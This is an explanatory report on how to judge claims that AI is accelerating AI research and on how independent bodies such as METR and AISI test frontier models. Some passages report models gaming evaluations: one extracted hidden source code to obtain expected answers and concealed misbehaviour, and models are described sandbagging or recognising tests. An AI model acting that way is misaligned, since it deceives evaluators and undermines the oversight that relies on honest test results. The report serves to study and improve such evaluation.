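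Readers can also check the two headline figures against each other. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers with an excellent coding agent seem unlikely to type more by hand than they used to. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher than 80%, or much of the rest is automatic, as Anthropic suggests.

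Neither figure measures progress. Anthropic itself says that producing eight times as much code almost certainly overstates its productivity gain, because the figure counts quantity and not quality. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which relays a story from Ars Technica, describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased the code developers produced but not the software the firms shipped. Anthropic may well use agents better than the average firm, but its human reviewers have also struggled to keep up with the extra code.

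In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research employees how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company used in its February risk report. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such things accurately.

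METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value in its own survey of AI use that month. AI may help someone finish a task ten times faster, but the gain in value is small if the task was hardly worth doing. A possible example comes from Anthropic, where Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of error in April. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful because they made the errors a thousand times rarer. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so Claude probably didn't save it four years of work.

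A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" because a company does different work once it has AI. The objection applies to the measure Anthropic introduced in September. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the time it would take a person, so the percentage can rise considerably when Claude leads a long task that nobody would previously have bothered with.

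OpenAI's most informative activity figures may be those that show what agents do little of. The company classified the text agents produced into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Share of text is an imperfect measure, though, because a plan that determines three months of work may take up one page, while the code for it fills thousands. A better measure would count how many of the plans researchers adopted came from an agent.

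### Whether agents succeed

In October, OpenAI's agents completed unaided 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and warned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate.

The reported improvement in agents' success rate could, in principle, come entirely from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If a fifth of the tasks researchers delegate in March are easy, the agents succeed 24% of the time. If researchers learn what agents are good at, and half of the tasks they delegate in October are easy, the rate rises to 45%.

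The figures could also understate the agents' progress, since OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as agents improved. OpenAI could settle the matter by giving its March and October models the same tasks.

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make such code four times faster. The improvement between models is real, but the size of the multiple depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic also warns against treating it as the speed-up of a real training run.

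Averages can also hide the tasks that slow research down. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If a project needs both, its finish date will often depend on the weaker skill.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses an AI system to judge whether its agents succeeded. It reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude counted a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. But the agent may have made a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic could check for this by having engineers re-examine a random sample of the sessions counted as successful a month later.

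Anthropic ran a useful check on another of its tests. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A judge, again Claude, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common in research, Claude would win about 42% of the time, so a minister who heard only the 64% figure would be badly misled. The trend is still informative, because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had won 51% of the time on the first set.

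### From faster tasks to faster research

Even a large and genuine gain on some tasks may speed up research only slightly. The formula for Amdahl's law shows how much:

> Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, those 40 days become five. The other 60 days don't change, so the whole project takes 65 days and is about 1.5 times faster (100/65).

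| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 8 times faster | Overall speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 20 |

The share of research work that AI speeds up matters much more than the size of the speedup. Raising that share from 40% to 80% more than doubles the overall gain, whereas making coding infinitely fast hardly helps a company whose researchers spent only 40% of their time on it. Officials should therefore give more weight to news that AI has begun to choose experiments than to news that it writes code even faster.

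Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines of code, while s is a share of working time, and deciding what to build or finding out why an experiment failed may produce no code. The eight times also counts lines, so k is probably smaller. Putting these two figures into the formula gives 3.3, which is therefore not a reliable estimate. Companies also have to measure s before AI arrives. In the example above, coding took 40% of the time before AI but only five of the 65 days afterwards, so a survey done after AI arrived would give about 8%.

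Google DeepMind has published figures for both the speedup of one part of its work and the resulting overall saving. In 2025 its AlphaEvolve system found a way to make one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. This implies that the operation had taken only about 5% of the training time.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work, so it can underestimate how much AI speeds up research. If code takes almost no effort to write, researchers can switch to methods that need a lot of code and fewer of their own hours. They can also try five versions of an idea instead of guessing which will work. A speed-up may also compound, since better models help to build the next ones.

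### Limited computing power

Most AI research needs chips as well as people. If agents let a team prepare experiments three times faster but the team has the same number of chips, the experiments wait in a queue.

A simple formula that economists use can give a sense of the effect. Suppose that the pace of progress depends equally on research labour and computing power:

> Pace of progress = √(research labour × computing power)

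Doubling both research labour and computing power doubles the pace of research, while doubling only one multiplies it by about 1.4. If agents make research labour 3.3 times as productive and computing power stays the same, the pace is multiplied by 1.8. But the agents also run on chips, and if they take a fifth of the computing power that experiments used before, that figure falls to about 1.6.

Nobody knows whether labour and computing power count equally, or how easily one can replace the other. If every useful experiment needed a fixed amount of computing power and the chips were already busy, faster coding would add nothing, and agents could help only by choosing better experiments. But agents might also get more work out of each chip. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model ran a training process that improved the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%.

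OpenAI's data suggest that its researchers have plenty of uses for any spare chips. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, researchers used 59% less computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models, but they used more on other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. When OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. Staff evidently value both computing power and coding agents, so growth in either could explain the rise in experiments.

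### Measures of faster progress

The published measures of results avoid many of these problems because they show whether the models themselves are improving faster. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines scores from many tests into one number, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have versions of it.

METR examined Anthropic's version while working inside the company from August to October, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a lower estimate of 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores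 were too low or because it tunes its models less to the tests than others do.

This is the best published evidence that AI research has sped up, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If 80% is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. However, METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

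People have produced a similar acceleration before without much help from agents. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. One new idea apparently more than doubled the pace. METR's baseline period began six months before that release, so some of Anthropic's later acceleration could be a delayed effect of the same idea.

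A company can also hide a good deal by reporting only whether a figure is above or below a threshold. Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two in a confidential version and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers would have learned more if the company had said that the figure was about two and uncertain.

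Both companies recently published another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI released figures going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Loss also falls when a company simply trains a larger model on more chips, so falling loss on its own can't show whether AI is speeding up research.

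### Discoveries that anyone can count

If AI greatly speeds up research, the effect should also appear outside the companies. In August 2026 METR gathered public records of discoveries in several fields and looked for a change in pace since about January. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had found at least 18 of the 39. The consequences grew less than these totals, since counts of more serious flaws generally rose less. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more newly disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have used, though some attacks may come later.

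METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though this was hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new papers on combinatorics in July, compared with 377 in January, but a paper doesn't necessarily contain a discovery. The note is now out of date on this point, because AI's largest results in mathematics came in the following months.

The field most relevant to recursive self-improvement is algorithmic optimisation, finding ways to do the same computation with less time or computing power. METR examined seven long-running records and found no clear acceleration in any of them. One came from a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, which closely resembles what developers do on a far larger scale. AI contributed five improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. The chess program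 Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate, and its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

METR called this something of a puzzle. People may have spent much more on finding security flaws than on optimisation, or today's AI may be worse at optimisation. Companies may also be making discoveries that they have strong reasons to keep secret. Anthropic even limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model would help outsiders develop frontier models.

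The public evidence therefore can't rule out that research inside Anthropic has doubled its pace. But if agents were already very good at making AI training more efficient, enthusiasts with similar agents would probably have broken the public optimisation records more often. Officials should treat this as moderate evidence against the most dramatic claims about the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence about the months since, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. METR can update the data, so it would be worth checking for later changes in the records.

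### Better indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has automated AI research and what the effects are. Several concern human oversight, because a company could speed up its research and lose track of what its AI agents are doing. The table groups related indicators and compares them with the four company reports and a few other disclosures.

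| What Chan and colleagues would measure | Nearest figure that companies publish |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of research skills | Both companies regularly publish test scores |
| How people, AI, and people working with AI perform on the same research tasks | No controlled comparison in the four reports |
| The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance | No such figure in the four reports |
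| Staff views on how much AI helps | Anthropic's poll of 130 people and OpenAI's survey of 101 |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI says that people still make them, but gives no measurement |
| Whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; how many defects get through; what AI may do without approval | Anthropic's September measure of how well it oversees its agents covers part of this |
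| Tests for misaligned behaviour; real attempts by AI to subvert research | Test results, and reports of individual incidents |
| How researchers spend their time; how many researchers there are | OpenAI's estimate of how much effort goes to each research area |
| How companies divide their computing power; its share of research spending | Anthropic's division of its computing power; OpenAI's comparison of agent use with labour costs |

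Companies have started to publish many of these figures, or close equivalents. But heavy use of agents alone would raise several of them. If a company tells every researcher to run ten agents, more of its computing power will go to agents, spending on computing will rise relative to salaries, and staff will report using AI more, even if the research goes no faster.

Compute efficiency is one of the two missing indicators that would best distinguish real acceleration from heavy use of AI. It tracks how much the computing power needed to reach a given score falls each year. Suppose a developer needed 100 units of computing power to reach a certain score in 2025, 50 in 2026 and 10 in 2027. Its efficiency would have doubled in the first year and risen fivefold in the second. That would be acceleration, whereas doubling every year would be steady progress. Buying more chips or running more agents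 can't raise efficiency unless it leads to better methods.

Chan and colleagues rate this indicator as moderately to highly feasible, because researchers can often calculate it from models that companies have already trained. But a human idea as good as reasoning models would also raise efficiency, and the extra experiments a company can run with more chips might too. To know the usual pace, officials would also need several years of figures from before agents became common.

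The other indicator is a controlled comparison of people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. Unlike compute efficiency, it would show whether AI caused the difference. If people with AI did much better than AI alone, human researchers would still be contributing something important. If that gap disappeared on open-ended tasks, the developer would be close to an automated AI researcher. But these experiments are expensive, and participants' skills vary from year to year. Companies may also dislike either result, because a large gap undermines their marketing of AI agents and no gap could alarm the public about jobs or loss of control.

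Governments could ask for both together, since the first measures how much faster research is going and the second helps explain why. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as an industry total. Some governments may require this by law.

### Questions to ask about any figure

An official who has only a press release and an hour with the company can still learn a lot by asking five questions.

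1. **What is the figure a share or a multiple of?** The company should give the baseline period, the absolute numbers and the people or tasks it counted. If it has changed its definition since the last report, it should recalculate the old figure too.
2. **Who chose the tasks, and did the choice change?** The most convincing answer is a fixed set of tasks that the company gave to both its old and its new models.
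3. **Who classified the successes?** If an AI system did, the company should say how often people who checked a random sample disagreed with it, and how many uncertain cases it left out.
4. **What else changed over the same period?** More chips, more staff, higher prices or a new training method might explain the rise.
5. **What would have lowered the figure?** Ask what the company would have expected to see if agents had made no difference to the pace of research. If the answer is "much the same", the figure measures use.

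## Testing the models independently

An official who asks all five questions still depends on the company for the answers. Outsiders can find some answers by running capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under stated conditions. The results are easiest to trust when they come from an independent evaluator, one that doesn't depend on the developer for money, access or the right to publish. Few testers are independent in all three ways, but several published useful results in late 2026.

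### How to run an evaluation

The tester first chooses tasks that bear on the claim. A computer science quiz would be nearly useless for testing whether AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a much more relevant test. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning (giving an existing model extra training) run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models to use. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could improve the result by choosing easier work to delegate. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

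Next, the tester needs the right version of the model. Customers use a version with safeguards that make it refuse some requests, so it may fail a hacking test that the same model would pass without them. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Testing the customer version shows what customers could do with the model, but less about what a thief or the developer's own staff could do without the safeguards.

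Drawing out a model's best performance, which testers call elicitation, takes skill. To work on a long task, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on the SWE-bench software test by almost 40% compared with a basic one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose and adjust the scaffold on a small set of tasks, then run the real test on a separate, larger set, so that they don't tune the scaffold to the test. The score also depends on how long the model is allowed to think, so for GPT-5.6 OpenAI published a curve of scores at different levels of effort.

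A score is hard to interpret until skilled people have taken the same test. On AISI's open-ended science questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a model that scored 50% would have beaten the experts in both. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, usually with the same instructions as the model. These professionals don't know the project as an employee would, and METR thinks its estimates of how long an expert needs are probably too high. A two-hour task in METR's sense is one that a new hire could finish in two hours.

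Finally, the tester reports how uncertain the result is. AISI normally repeats each task ten times, and METR runs each one six times. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The tasks are also only a sample of those METR might have used. METR (2026) explains in a March note on its methods that it recalculates each result many times from random selections of tasks and attempts, and uses the spread of results as its margin of error.

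METR's staff also check for cheating. They use keywords and AI to search the records of each run, and several people then review anything suspicious. With repairs and reviews, a whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, although in theory the roughly 1,000 runs take only about a day.

### Who does the testing

| Tester | What it is | How it gets access | What it can do with a bad result |
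|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | A research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Developers let it test some models before release | Warn ministers and the public |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of the US Commerce Department | Developers cooperate voluntarily | Warn the rest of the government |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | It can require access by law | Start a process that can end in fines or withdrawal of the model |
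| METR | A nonprofit | Developers provide access and free use, and it also tests public models | Publish, in some cases after the developer's review |
| Epoch AI | A research group | Mostly models that the public can use | Publish |

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers may therefore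 be less free to refuse early access than "voluntary" suggests, and outsiders can't tell what the government tests or what counts as passing.

The EU AI Office has the clearest legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint outside experts to help. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the office's approval to release a model.

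All of these bodies have far too few people to test every model for every risk. AISI studied more than 30 systems in its first two years. METR's main capability report in November 2026 had eleven contributors, and METR says on its website that it has limited capacity and skips some releases entirely. After an update in May, its list of time-horizon results still had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Thirty days is enough to run an existing test, but AISI took five months to build its hardest one.

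### AISI's hardest simulated network

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete it. The model succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

AISI then built harder simulations, including one called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The simulated network follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a company. In earlier simulations AISI had planted a weak route for models to find, but it put none in Zero Energy.

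| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its simulations before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

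OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", and AISI concluded that the results supported that rating for both models. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is a reasonable test of whether a model can attack a protected target from a broad goal, although it is a single simulated network.

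The evidence that the models can exploit unknown flaws in many real systems is weaker. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private AI security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI's rating doesn't require both abilities, so the two sets of results are compatible. The model scored higher on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ratings of difficulty are an unreliable guide to what is difficult for AI.

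AISI's conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, the simulated company had no security team, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. At a real company, somebody might notice an intruder within 15 hours. In June, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by NCSC and AISI's parent department, DSIT, had similarly cautioned that a high score in an artificial environment does not necessarily mean that a model will find and fix real flaws.

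Even so, a government body that doesn't sell AI found that OpenAI had not exaggerated an alarming claim about its own models. An official should now take OpenAI's cyber ratings more seriously. But the test involved no AI research, so it gives very little support to OpenAI's goal for March 2028.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI got a much less impressive result when it gave models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that ordinary benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. They wanted tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, that require gathering context and using several tools. Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to human work.

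The October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including the two newest. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the standard for an Epoch AI employee on any task.

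A model can score 82% and still fail every task because the score gives credit for each part it does well. For example, a research article with correct figures, clear charts and good grammar may still be unpublishable if it leaves out the main finding. Hong found weaknesses of this kind in the research tasks, where models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out what mattered. The models did better on some other work, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Although no model met the standard, the models could still be useful, because an employer might save a lot of time by having a person correct an 82% draft.

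Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, yet they were 17 points apart on this work. An official relying on the index would have missed the difference. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a reason to be cautious about the success rates in the previous section, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI to judge whether their agents succeeded.

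The test used only a few tasks from one small research organisation, so it can't represent office work in general, or even AI research. The graders may also have been strict because they were judging a possible replacement for themselves. Hong's results are most useful as evidence against the claim that today's models can already replace researchers.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

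METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need only minutes. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

> Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

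Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. If β is 1, it will succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, it will succeed that often only on tasks of two and a half hours or less. A business that needs reliable work should therefore ask for the 80% horizon as well as the longer 50% one.

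METR published its latest measurements of public models on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

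The models did badly on the parts of the November tests that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check so quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. These results matter a great deal for the goal of building an automated AI researcher, which would have to choose its own experiments.

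A time horizon can't be measured reliably when it is much longer than the tasks in the test. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added much longer tasks for the November update, so it can now measure longer horizons, but the problem will return if horizons keep doubling every few months. Hiring several professionals for a month per task would be extremely expensive, so testers may have to rely increasingly on estimates of how long people would need.

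GPT-5.6 Sol caused METR a different problem in June, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it treated runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
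| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the test can measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. A minister who saw only "11 hours" or only "270 hours" would not have known how little METR had been able to establish.

### How results can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI acknowledges it may generally underestimate what models can do. Developers also know their own models better than any outsider who has had access for a week. An official who reads that a model failed should ask how much the tester spent, and whether the developer's engineers saw the failed runs and agreed the model could not have done better.

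Leaked questions have the opposite effect, because a model may have seen the answers in training. AISI keeps its most sensitive tasks secret, and METR tests open models only on hosting services that won't store its private tasks. Leaks can also come through an evaluator's sponsor. Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders had to take its word for that. Faulty questions are a problem too. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

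Some models recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual or deliberately do worse, which is known as sandbagging. AISI found that models released up to October 2025 could sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to sandbagging unprompted. Forkast reports that in one sandbagging test by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, the model tried to work out what the testers wanted to see, but in about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong about what they were measuring. A model that guessed more accurately would be harder to catch. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence than passing one, because a model that fails may be hiding an ability, whereas it could pass without the ability only by cheating.

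Unrealistic test conditions can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Zero Energy was easier than a real attack because it had no security team. METR's tasks are much tidier than ordinary work, and METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks the answer. But a model being tested may also lack the documents, colleagues and past conversations it would have in a real job.

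Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Even a much better model could hardly score higher, so someone watching only these scores would think progress had stopped. On the Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. AISI can still compare models by time and cost, but it will need a harder network to find out what the next one can't do.

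Outsiders mostly test models that are on sale or about to be, which is the most serious gap for a government worried about recursive self-improvement. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch, when OpenAI's staff could already have been using it for weeks. A developer may never sell its strongest model, and could be using that model to do AI research.

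### From a test result to a date

Even a perfect test of today's model can't confirm that another system will exist by March 2028. Using the test to predict a future system requires assumptions about how fast AI will improve and which ability that system needs.

Suppose that an automated AI researcher must be able to complete projects that take a person 1,000 hours, or about six months. A model's 40-hour horizon would have to double between four and five times to reach 1,000 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 17 months, until around April 2028, which is very close to OpenAI's date. At eight months per doubling, it would take about 37 months, until around the end of 2029. If the system has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, it might need two more doublings, which would add seven months to the faster estimate and 16 to the slower one.

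Eight months is a realistic alternative doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then improved even faster. A ministry shouldn't treat any doubling time as settled when a specialist government institute can revise its own so much, so quickly. The calculation also assumes that today's agents only need to complete longer coding tasks to become automated researchers, but METR's judgement tasks suggest otherwise.

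Disappointing results go out of date just as quickly. The best average score on Epoch AI's work tasks rose from 65% to 82% within a month, though the two scores are comparable only if Epoch AI graded both rounds equally strictly. METR's conclusion in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research gives no assurance about the models OpenAI has built since.

A series of tests can show whether a forecast is on course. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon should reach about 400 hours a year later if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, but only about 110 hours if it doubles every eight months. METR could tell those results apart if it has tasks long enough to measure them. An official could ask OpenAI now which figure it expects.

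### What makes an evaluator independent

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR wrote twelve of them in partnership with the developer, including all those about American models. The other three are about Chinese models, which METR tested without involving the companies. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with an American developer if it needs early access to that developer's next model.

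METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the right to publish also matters. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information.

METR defends the arrangement. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says OpenAI's review didn't lead it to change any conclusions or soften any wording. Developers will share more technical detail if they can be sure it won't leak. METR thinks outside testing is still experimental, and that formal oversight would make it harder while evaluators work out what to do.

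Critics can reply that an informal understanding protects METR only while OpenAI chooses to honour it. METR also wrote that it was free to publish the parts that relied only on now-public information, and some readers wondered whether it could not publish the rest. METR's main conclusion, that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, suited the company. With its own measurement in doubt, METR based that conclusion partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

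OpenAI approved the statement that its model cheated at a record rate and concealed misbehaviour, which is good evidence that it didn't censor this report heavily. So officials can give the report considerable weight. But if METR's next report on an OpenAI model contains no bad news, officials won't know whether there was none or whether OpenAI removed it. METR says that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust oversight.

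A better contract would give the developer a fixed number of days to remove trade secrets and details that help attackers. It would also let the evaluator say publicly that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. Evaluators working inside companies would need the same protection.

Public funding doesn't make AISI fully independent of AI developers. It needs their cooperation to test unreleased models, and its parent department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. A minister might therefore prefer not to hear that a major investor's product is dangerous.

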